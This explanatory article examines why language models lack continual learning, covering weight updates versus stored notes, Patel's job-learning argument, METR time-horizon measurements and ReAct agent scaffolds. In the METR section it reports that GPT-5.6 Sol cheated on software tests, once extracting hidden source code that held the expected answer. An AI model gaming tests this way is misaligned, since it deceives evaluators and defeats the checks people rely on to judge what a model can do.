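# Why large language models do not yet learn generally from experience

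## What counts as learning from experience in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers build it by training it on examples rather than by writing rules for it to follow. The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude now write software, search the web and carry out office work over many steps, but they gained nearly all of the ability they use in these jobs before their release. What a model works out during a job mostly disappears when the job ends. Models lack the ability to improve lastingly from experience during deployment without losing earlier abilities, which researchers call continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers regard the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, possibly the biggest one.

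Whether a language model learns from experience depends partly on what "learning" means. A model that uses a correction from five minutes ago has learned something, and so has a model that its developer retrained last month. The two processes have different limits, so it helps to have separate words for them.

### Training, deployment and the context window

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights together determine what the model does with its input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

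Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly learning to predict the next piece of a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a chosen set of examples, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Reinforcement learning is already learning from experience in a plain sense, since the model tries something and the outcome changes it. But for most models it happens before release, in environments the developer built.

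A language model's weights normally stop changing once it is deployed, that is, once people start using it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes training and use as phases that never overlap. Praising an answer in a chat does not change the weights. The publication *Transformer* considers this good for now, because hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated on everyone's feedback.

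A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour, because its output also depends on its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic compares it to working memory. If the window holds three worked examples of an unfamiliar task, the model will often solve a fourth correctly. Researchers call it in-context learning when the contents of the window change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

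On its own, a model only turns text into more text. To do a job, it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, a program that builds the model's context, runs its actions and stores information. The model and scaffold together make up an agent.

### Within an episode and between episodes

An episode is one continuous run in which the model keeps its context. It ends when the scaffold discards that context. An episode might be a two-minute chat or a full day of programming, and it may contain several attempts at the same task.

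Learning within an episode means getting better at a task during one run by using what happened earlier in that run. Learning between episodes means doing better in a later run because of something kept from an earlier one. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other. A programming agent that finds a bug on its sixth attempt, after using five failures to narrow the search, has learned within the episode, but if it keeps nothing, it will have to repeat the search the next time. A customer-service agent that keeps a file of each customer's preferences can improve between episodes and may still repeat the same mistake within one conversation.

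Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), make the same distinction in different terms. They call exchanges within one context window "turns", and interactions in separate windows belong to separate "sessions". They sort systems into four types by how far an adaptation reaches, though real products mix these types. A frozen system handles every query independently. An in-context system adapts over turns and resets when the session ends. A storage-based system writes to something outside the model and can read it back in a later session, and a parameter-based system changes its own parameters after deployment.

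### The update formula

Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, put all of this into one expression. Without their time indices it reads:

$$(\theta', s') = U(\theta, s, e)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and *s* for the persistent state, which is anything kept between episodes outside the weights, such as notes, stored cases, skills and tools. The experience *e* is the material available to learn from, such as a record of actions and their results, together with any rewards or corrections, and it can pool many episodes. The update rule *U* turns the old weights and state into the new ones, θ′ and *s*′. It can be a training run costing millions or a procedure that adds a line to a text file. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a similar formulation and allows an update rule that does nothing, so that a system that doesn't learn can be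 included in the same comparison.

When the weights are frozen, the expression reduces to *U*(θ, *s*, *e*) = (θ, *s*′), so anything the agent carries forward has to be stored in *s*. Zhao and colleagues include the current context in the state in their formal model of an agent. If *s* covers only what outlasts the episode, in-context learning changes neither θ nor *s*. It still changes the model's behaviour during the episode, because the output depends on both the weights and the context. The table below adapts Zhao and colleagues' comparison of mechanisms to this narrower definition of *s*.

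| Kind of learning | What happens | Weights θ | Persistent state *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Examples or earlier steps in the window guide later steps | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the scaffold saves something |
| Longer reasoning on one problem | The model spends more computation on search and checking | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the scaffold saves the outcome |
| Memory and reflection | The agent writes down records or lessons and retrieves them later | Unchanged | Changed |
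| Skill learning | The agent saves a procedure or a piece of code for reuse | Unchanged | Changed |
| Scaffold revision | The agent rewrites its own prompts, tools or control code | Usually unchanged | Changed |
| Test-time training | An algorithm adjusts weights, or a trainable memory, on the input at hand | Often changed, sometimes only until the next input | Changed if a trainable memory persists |
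| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on deployment records | A training run absorbs past episodes | Changed | May hold stored examples for later training |

The equation describes a change, and nothing in it guarantees an improvement. A false note satisfies it as well as a true one does.

### One discovery, three places to keep it

Suppose a company asks a programming agent to fix a bug. The agent edits the code and runs the company's automated tests, and forty of them fail with connection errors. It undoes the edit and reruns the tests. The same forty fail, so the edit cannot be the cause. The agent reads the logs, finds that the tests need a local database service to be running, and starts the service. All the tests then pass. The record of this episode is *e*.

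If the discovery stays in the context, the agent will start the service before every later test run in the same episode. This is real learning, and it may be enough for a single job. But when the episode ends, the weights and *s* are unchanged, so the next agent to run the suite gets forty connection errors and has to read the logs again.

The agent might instead change *s* by adding the instruction "start the database before running the tests" to a file. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, works similarly. Each session starts with a fresh context window, into which the scaffold loads instructions that users have written in files named CLAUDE.md and notes that Claude has written from users' corrections. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats both as context, not as enforced settings. The file therefore affects the agent's behavior through in-context learning, which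 happens anew in each episode. For the note to help, it has to be correct, the scaffold has to load it, and the model has to act on it. An advantage is that any employee can read, correct or delete the note.

Training the discovery into the weights takes more steps. Some person or process must turn the episode into training examples, perhaps by pairing descriptions of this company's code with the right first command, and then adjust θ until the model starts the database without a reminder. The knowledge then takes up no room in the context and doesn't depend on a file. But the change affects every user of those weights, including companies whose tests need no database, unless the training has taught the model to tell the cases apart. If the company changes its setup, the knowledge can't be removed by deleting a line from a file. The training can also damage unrelated abilities, which is called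 catastrophic forgetting.

The file is a much better tool for this particular fact, so the argument for changing the weights has to rest on things that are harder to write down.

### Facts, skills and learning in general

An agent that learns the test suite needs its database has learned a fact about one company. If it learns to suspect the environment rather than the code when forty tests fail at once, it has learned a skill that would also help at a company that has never used a database. Pacchiardi and colleagues formally distinguish factual knowledge, such as a memorised access key or a customer's billing record, from capabilities, which range from narrow proficiencies to broad ones such as how far ahead a system can plan.

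Agent developers blur the distinction by using the word "skill" for a stored file of instructions. Such a file may not produce skilled work, and the only way to find out is to watch the agent use it. Asking the agent what it remembers is not enough, because an agent can correctly name the service that its tests require and then run the tests without starting it. Zhao and colleagues make a similar complaint about memory benchmarks such as LoCoMo, which test whether a system can answer questions about past conversations but not whether the retained information improves its later work.

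Skills can also be narrow. After a hundred episodes, an agent might be excellent with one company's code but no better than before at contract law, or even with another company's code. To distinguish these cases, Zhao and colleagues propose five tiers, each of which requires all the tiers below it. On the first tier, fixed rules determine what the agent keeps, when it updates and how it reuses what it has kept. On the second, the agent makes those decisions itself, but only within a given family of tasks. On the third, it carries its way of learning into unfamiliar domains without needing people to design a new procedure for each one, and it retains what it already knew. Learning generally from experience, in the sense that matters for generally capable AI, begins at this tier. The top two tiers concern research. On the fourth, the agent designs its own investigations, and on the fifth it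 also chooses its own problems. Zhao and colleagues place current agents such as Codex and Claude Cowork on the first tier, with early signs of the second.

### What would make it effective

The most usable definition comes from *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong. It calls an agent a continual learner if the agent undergoes persistent updates during deployment, which is close to a yes-or-no matter. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and depends on whether the agent updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently from those updates, and avoids catastrophically forgetting what it could do before. Zhao and colleagues similarly define continual learning in agents as using interaction records and feedback to update the harness state, the weights or both, in order to improve later performance while preserving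 earlier capabilities. They also explicitly require reuse, meaning that what the agent retains must help it in later tasks.

Two of these requirements have standard measures, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* applies to notes and weight updates alike. A learner goes through *K* tasks in order, and after each stage the experimenters test it on all of them. Write $A_j(i)$ for its accuracy on task *j* after stage *i*, with $A_j(0)$ for the untouched model. Then backward transfer (BWT) and forward transfer (FWT) are two averages over tasks:

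$$\text{BWT} = \underset{j=1,\dots,K-1}{\text{mean}}\big[A_j(K) - A_j(j)\big] \qquad \text{FWT} = \underset{j=2,\dots,K}{\text{mean}}\big[A_j(j-1) - A_j(0)\big]$$

Backward transfer compares a learner's final score on each earlier task with its score just after training on that task, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks helped with a task the learner had not yet trained on. For example, if an agent scores 80% on accounting after learning accounting, but 60% after then learning law, its backward transfer is −20 points. If learning accounting raised its law score from 50% to 55% before it studied any law, its forward transfer is +5 points. Neither metric measures sample efficiency, which is how much experience the agent needed to make its gains.

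The same paper is more explicit than the others that learning includes discarding outdated knowledge. It defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes, and some changes make old knowledge false. If the company moves its tests to a hosted database, the agent should drop the old instruction and keep the rest of its knowledge unchanged. An agent that never forgets anything would fail to do this, a failure the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing".

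### Whether stored notes count

Researchers who agree on most of this still disagree about the file in the example, partly because of the field's history. Research on continual learning grew out of a 1989 finding that training a network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before. For decades, researchers studied how to update weights without this loss. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how learning has since spread from the weights to several places outside the model.

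Zhao and colleagues and Pacchiardi and colleagues count stored notes as learning from experience without reservation, and Pacchiardi and colleagues also count adaptation within a single session. The LessWrong series counts both. It treats CLAUDE.md files as early forms of continual learning, and learning in a very long context as a weaker form than weight updates that persist indefinitely. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) goes further, arguing that updates to learned context should be the main way agents learn from experience. Letta has a commercial interest in this position because it develops agents with this kind of memory.

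On the other side, Transformer describes modern language models as incapable of continual learning because they have no counterpart to the hippocampus, the brain structure that stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones. The researcher Steven Byrnes uses a stricter notion of "real" continual learning, which requires the weights to keep changing. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that notes help, but that a model cannot fit arbitrarily many of them into its context. It adds that nobody can distil every context into the weights either, and leaves open whether combining notes with training would be enough.

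Changing a model's weights is not always enough to count as learning from experience. A developer could collect successful records from its programming agent each month and train the next release on them. *U* would then alter θ using deployment experience, but *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* denies that this counts as continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude new releases and one-off fine-tuning, because these are deliberate acts by a developer or user rather than the continuous, autonomous adaptation they are concerned with.

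Part of this disagreement is about the word "learning". If learning means lasting improvement, wherever it is stored, then a note counts whenever it makes later work better and breaks nothing. The remaining dispute is whether text given to a frozen model can do everything that changed weights could do. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes, from experiments on one small model, that methods confined to prompts and notes fall short in most of the conditions tested. The LessWrong series suggests the same may be true of larger systems, because language models seem to cope badly with many interrelated ideas held in context at once. What an engineer learns over several years with the same code might run into that limit, though a one-line instruction about a database would not.

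## The argument that learning on the job is the missing capability

Much of what makes an experienced employee useful is knowledge that the employee picked up after starting the job. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, built an argument about AI on this observation in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are valuable as workers mainly because they improve with practice. They build up context, examine their own failures and find small efficiencies.
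2. Language models do not improve in this way.
3. Prompts, notes and the available kinds of further training do not make up for it.
4. Models will therefore not replace most skilled workers until they can learn on the job.

Patel drew mostly on his own experience. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building language model tools for his podcast, to clean up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These are short tasks that involve only language, which ought to suit the models, and he rated their work five out of ten. His larger complaint was that their work didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked, and he found no way to get a model to learn like that.

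Patel did see models learn within a session. When he rejected a paragraph the model had drafted and showed it his own version, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved. But the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even if progress stopped, white-collar jobs could be automated within five years.

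### The saxophone lesson

A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel asks readers to imagine a teacher who instead gives each student one attempt, sends her away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised and fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for the student after him. No notes would produce a saxophonist this way, because each player has to make the adjustments for herself. Patel thinks users of language models are in the same position as this teacher. They can keep rewriting the prompt, but the model itself retains nothing from earlier sessions.

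Patel didn't think automatic summaries solved the problem. Claude Code can compress a long session into a summary and continue from there, but he found that it would then often undo an optimisation that had taken him and the model a lot of work to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside programming, where less of the work is text.

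Patel is right that some skills are hard to write down, but the second student in the analogy is a beginner, and a language model usually isn't. Written advice helps someone who already plays a similar instrument far more than it helps a beginner. How much notes can help a model therefore depends on how much relevant skill it has from training, and it has a lot for cleaning up transcripts.

### Why laboratories train in so many skills

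In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument about the laboratories' own behaviour. AI companies pay a supply chain of firms to build reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings that score a model's attempts at tasks such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel calls this "pre-baking" skills. He argues that it is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, generally capable AI is not close, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might need before their first day at work.

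There is an obvious reply, which Patel considers himself: it is cheaper to train a skill once than to have the model learn it again for every customer. Suppose an Excel environment costs $10 million, and teaching Excel on the job would cost each of 100,000 customers $500. On-the-job teaching would then cost $50 million in total, so the laboratory should build the environment even if its model is an excellent learner. In general, training in advance makes sense whenever

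$$C < N \times c$$

where *C* is the cost of training the skill once, *N* the number of customers who need it and *c* the cost of teaching it to the model for one customer.

Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but says most jobs depend heavily on skills for which *N* is tiny. He describes a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because the laboratory would need a separate training pipeline for the way it prepares slides and for each of its other small tasks, while a human assistant just needs someone to explain them.

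This answer saves the argument about jobs but weakens the argument about what laboratories believe. One would expect a company to spend on Excel skills whether its model learns well or poorly, because *N* is enormous in either case. A laboratory might also expect good learners in three years and still want to sell a model that can use Excel this year. Heavy spending on skills that only a handful of customers need would be much better evidence for Patel's reading.

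Pre-baking skills into a model during training might even produce a general learner. One *AI 2027* author, replying to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, suggested that training in enough varied environments could produce agents that work out an unfamiliar situation as they go and keep notes. The author, whose *AI 2027* is a scenario about rapid AI progress, also pointed out that a company could run tens of thousands of copies of a model. Even if the copies together needed a thousand times more data than a person, they could collect it faster than a person could learn the job. Pooling experience this way would fail for skills that offer few chances to practise, such as winning a war.

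### Could AI researchers solve it first?

Another defence of the laboratories' strategy is that they only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers can then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel called this "super implausible" because he doubted that systems without the basic learning abilities of children would solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century. The *AI 2027* author answered that AI only has to speed up the usual research. If on-the-job learning is ten years away at today's pace, heavy automation of coding and analysis might compress most of those years into one to three.

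METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control. If that is right, models can speed up research considerably without learning as people do.

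The finding is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". Faster progress on benchmarks also does not show that researchers are closer to a method for learning on the job, but it does make Patel's dismissal look too quick. He may agree, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a roundup of reactions to the METR report, includes him among the people who moved towards shorter timelines. His 2025 forecasts are therefore a poor guide to his current ones.

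### Would ordinary fine-tuning be enough?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed reply to the June essay, in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that a model could run the training itself. He thought nobody had yet packaged this as an easy-to-use feature mainly because developers had easier improvements to make elsewhere.

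Patel had already rejected reinforcement learning as a substitute because his editors did not need a custom environment for every part of their work. Greenblatt replied that training does not have to work that way. People seem to learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly, from a colleague's reaction or their own judgement, and adjusting. An algorithm could update a model on the same signals. Models would benefit less than people do because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each update. Greenblatt considers both differences a matter of degree and says models are improving on both.

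Neither Patel nor Greenblatt tested fine-tuning. Prompting didn't work for Patel, but that doesn't show what fine-tuning would have done, and Greenblatt's claim is an informed guess. A trial with a few hundred of Patel's corrected transcripts would settle whether fine-tuning works for that task, but not whether it could teach a model everything an editor learns in six months, much of which never appears in a corrected transcript.

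Greenblatt's second, broader objection was that something other than learning on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks. In June 2025, models could not match what a human software engineer achieved in three hours. An engineer can learn little about a project in that time, so months of accumulated experience cannot explain the difference. Greenblatt thought the models were simply bad agents or got confused. Patel's own forecasts are compatible with this. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn on the job as well as a person does. So he too expected AI to do some demanding office work before it could learn like an employee.

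### What models achieved with fixed weights

METR's best-known measurements test that expectation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the horizon from four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

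Each new model gained its better abilities from its developer's training and then ran with fixed weights, so none had to retain what it learned in deployment to reach this level. Greenblatt was evidently right that other limits mattered in 2025, since developers greatly reduced them while the one Patel worried about, the inability to learn on the job, remained.

As METR itself has stressed, the exact figures deserve little trust. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and The Decoder counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more among the 228 in the later suite. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests so often that its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators treated the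 cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer (METR, 2026).

The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A steady doubling time doesn't mean that each doubling is equally hard, though. Lee also notes that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of the work people do, a problem that more data would not fix.

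Self-contained tasks remove most of the benefit of having worked somewhere for a year. So does the choice of people the models are compared with. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), explains that METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and that a specialist in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster. Some of that difference is what Patel means by learning on the job. Because METR's horizons compare models with capable newcomers, they could keep rising for years without showing whether a model can catch up with an experienced employee.

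Results from real workplaces are much worse. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI, Naam finds that models handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI at an 80% success rate. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark at the same success rate are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Missing workplace knowledge probably explains some of this gap, but messy goals, weak judgement and the difficulty of checking the work could also explain much of it.

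Weak judgement clearly plays a part. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, looked at abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Even so, the newest models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". A talented new employee might also fail at this task and would usually improve with experience, whereas the models had already improved somewhat through better training.

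### Customers and revenue

Patel also argues that the revenue of AI laboratories shows that their models lack something important. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he argues that companies would spend trillions on models that could do their jobs. The laboratories earn much less than that. Some people attribute the limited use of AI in business to the slow spread of all new technology, an explanation he calls "cope". Companies hire strangers all the time, he argues, and a model with human-like abilities would be easier to take on than a stranger, because it could read a firm's files in minutes and the firm could copy an instance that had already worked well.

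The comparison shows that models were not drop-in replacements for most staff, but it can't show why. A firm might hold back because a model never gets to know its business, because the model makes serious, unpredictable mistakes, or because nobody knows who is responsible for those mistakes. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May 2026 that a new record for autonomy would not by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Trust also depends partly on learning, since people would soon stop trusting an employee who repeated a corrected mistake every morning.

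Fast-growing revenue would not refute Dwarkesh Patel's argument either, because he expected laboratories to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) predict in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few high-return sectors, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. Revenue could then grow enormously while most jobs stayed the same.

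Costs on a single project are more informative than total revenue. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 documented improvements, and compared the cost of each gain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. Agents often do simple, cheap work faster than people but fall behind as budgets and difficulty grow. Patel's argument predicts this pattern, but a shortage of original ideas would also produce it, and the project's maintainer found many of the models' ideas unoriginal.

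### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People who call continual learning the bottleneck can mean that it is necessary for general capability, that it is the biggest current limit on how useful models are, or that it is the last problem left to solve. These claims need different evidence, and any one could be true without the others.

Whether learning on the job is necessary depends on what counts as general capability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both scored 0% on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

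The zero was the largest single gap in GPT-5's profile, but it accounted for only 10 of the 43 missing points. It is also limited evidence about learning, because a decent notes file would help with all of the sample questions. In these, the model has to recall a grocery list, summarise the ending of a novel draft from the day before, or format a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues add that their score does not directly predict automation.

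Equal weights treat memory as one strength among ten, which Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers a mistake. He asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) turns a similar worry into arithmetic by using averages that do not let strength in one area make up for failure in another. The ordinary average of ten scores $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$ adds them, while the geometric mean multiplies them:

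$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{10} x_i\Big)^{1/10}$$

GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero because one of its ten scores, the one for memory, is zero. This doesn't show that memory is necessary, because choosing the geometric mean already assumes that all ten abilities are necessary.

Patel's June essay mainly argues that the lack of lasting learning is the largest present limit on models. Whether that is true depends on the job. He is probably right about a video editor who must learn one channel's taste, but he was probably wrong about the software tasks of 2025, since models improved so much at them without learning on the job. As developers remove other limits, the lack of lasting learning should account for a growing share of what remains, especially in jobs that depend on knowing one organisation well.

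In June Patel thought an AI that could learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent without further improvement in algorithms. By December he expected progress to be gradual, and thought that in 2030 he would be saying some other ability was missing too. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research fully before it matches the best human learners, so human-level learning could come very late without delaying other progress in AI. He estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ computing operations. The training runs he expected soon would use about 10²⁷, or some 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A model that learned as much as a person from each unit of computation would be vastly superhuman after one such run.

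## What agent scaffolds such as ReAct add, and what they leave out

A model with fixed weights can work for hours on one job only because a scaffold carries out its actions and shows it the results. The basic loop in most scaffolds resembles *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting. Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model wrote out its reasoning before it answered but could not look anything up, while other systems had models choose actions without writing out any reasoning.

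### How the loop works

At each turn, the model writes a thought, which is ordinary text about what to do next, and then an action in a format the scaffold recognises. The scaffold carries out the action and receives an observation, such as a search result or an error message. It appends all three to the context and calls the model again. If $c_t$ is the context at the start of turn *t*, then

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t,\; h_t,\; a_t,\; o_t), \qquad (h_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

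where $h_t$ is the thought, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the observation that follows it. The expression on the right means that the model, with weights θ, chooses its thought and action on the basis of the context so far. The context grows with every turn, but θ has no subscript because the weights stay the same.

In one task from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the agent has to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The run below is invented, but the task and the game's reply to an impossible action come from *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) by Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati.

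| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A spray bottle is probably in a cabinet. | Go to cabinet 2 | The cabinet contains a spray bottle. |
| 2 | The bottle has to go on the toilet. | Put the bottle on the toilet | Nothing happens. |
| 3 | That failed because the bottle is still in the cabinet. | Take the bottle from cabinet 2 | The agent now holds the bottle. |

The agent finishes the task in two more actions. The game gives no reason for the failure in turn 2, so the model has to work out from the context that it had not yet picked up the bottle. It learns this only within the episode, so an agent that starts the same game tomorrow can make the same mistake.

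### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with its weights frozen. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, each showing how a person had solved a similar task, including the person's thoughts. They tested the model on two interactive tasks, ALFWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop, and on two that involved looking things up in Wikipedia, HotpotQA and FEVER. In HotpotQA the model answers questions that draw on more than one article, and in FEVER it judges whether a claim is true.

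| Benchmark (% correct or solved) | ReAct | Actions without thoughts | Thoughts without actions | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 71 | 45 | – | 37 |
| WebShop | 40.0 | 30.1 | – | 29.1 |
| HotpotQA | 27.4 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 67.5 |
| FEVER | 60.9 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 89.5 |

The ALFWorld result attracted attention because the trained system, BUTLER, had imitated 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, while ReAct had two examples in its prompt. But ReAct's 71% success rate came from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%. BUTLER was also a fairly weak baseline. Other researchers had done much better by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model, on 3,553 games. Yao and colleagues left that result out of their comparison because the model had trained on all the task types together.

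On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting, which uses reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues read samples of the runs to find out why. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought prompting and for none with ReAct, which could check Wikipedia. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and only 16% of the chain-of-thought failures. In some of ReAct's reasoning errors, the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

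Verma and colleagues later questioned whether the thoughts explained ReAct's gains in ALFWorld. When they moved all the thoughts in the examples from between the actions to the beginning, three of the four models did better. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, while Claude Opus's fell from 56.6% to 50%. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase with no information about the task made little difference to two GPT-3.5 models and raised GPT-4's success rate, but lowered Claude Opus's to 30%. Their conclusion that the content of the thoughts hardly matters fits the GPT models better than it fits Opus.

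Success fell sharply when the examples showed a different kind of household task from the one the model had to do. Much of what looked like reasoning was probably the model copying a pattern from a closely matching, human-written example. The agents still received observations after their actions in every variation, so the study casts doubt on the value of the thoughts but not on the value of feedback.

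### From prompting to training

Yao and colleagues had already found that training could do more than examples in a prompt. On HotpotQA, ReAct performed worst of four prompting methods with two smaller versions of PaLM. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs, it became the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one.

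Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on whole runs. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast this with earlier training, in which a model gave one response to one prompt and received one score. In the newer kind, the model takes up to *T* steps, and training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R_t\Big]$$

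where $R_t$ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The steps include both writing text and calling tools, so the model can learn when to think, when to search and when to run a test. It no longer needs a prompt full of examples to show it.

When the context fills up, many scaffolds now replace the older part with a summary. Scaffolds also let the model read and write files, and some can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, a separate run with its own context that returns only its result. These features let a run last longer than a plain ReAct loop could, although a summary can drop an important detail, as Patel found with Claude Code.

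A simple scaffold can work well with a strong model. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that, with Claude Opus 4.5, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code solved 76.8% of a set of software problems, while a much more elaborate one solved 77.6%. The same short scaffold had solved 52.8% with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so in this case switching to the better model improved the result by 24 points, far more than the gain of less than one point from the more elaborate scaffold.

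### Can ReAct make a model worse?

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen 2.5-7B solved 29.9% of ALFWorld games when given only instructions, without worked examples, and 17.1% with ReAct prompting. The model has about 7 billion parameters, roughly one seventy-fifth as many as the PaLM model used in the original ReAct experiments.

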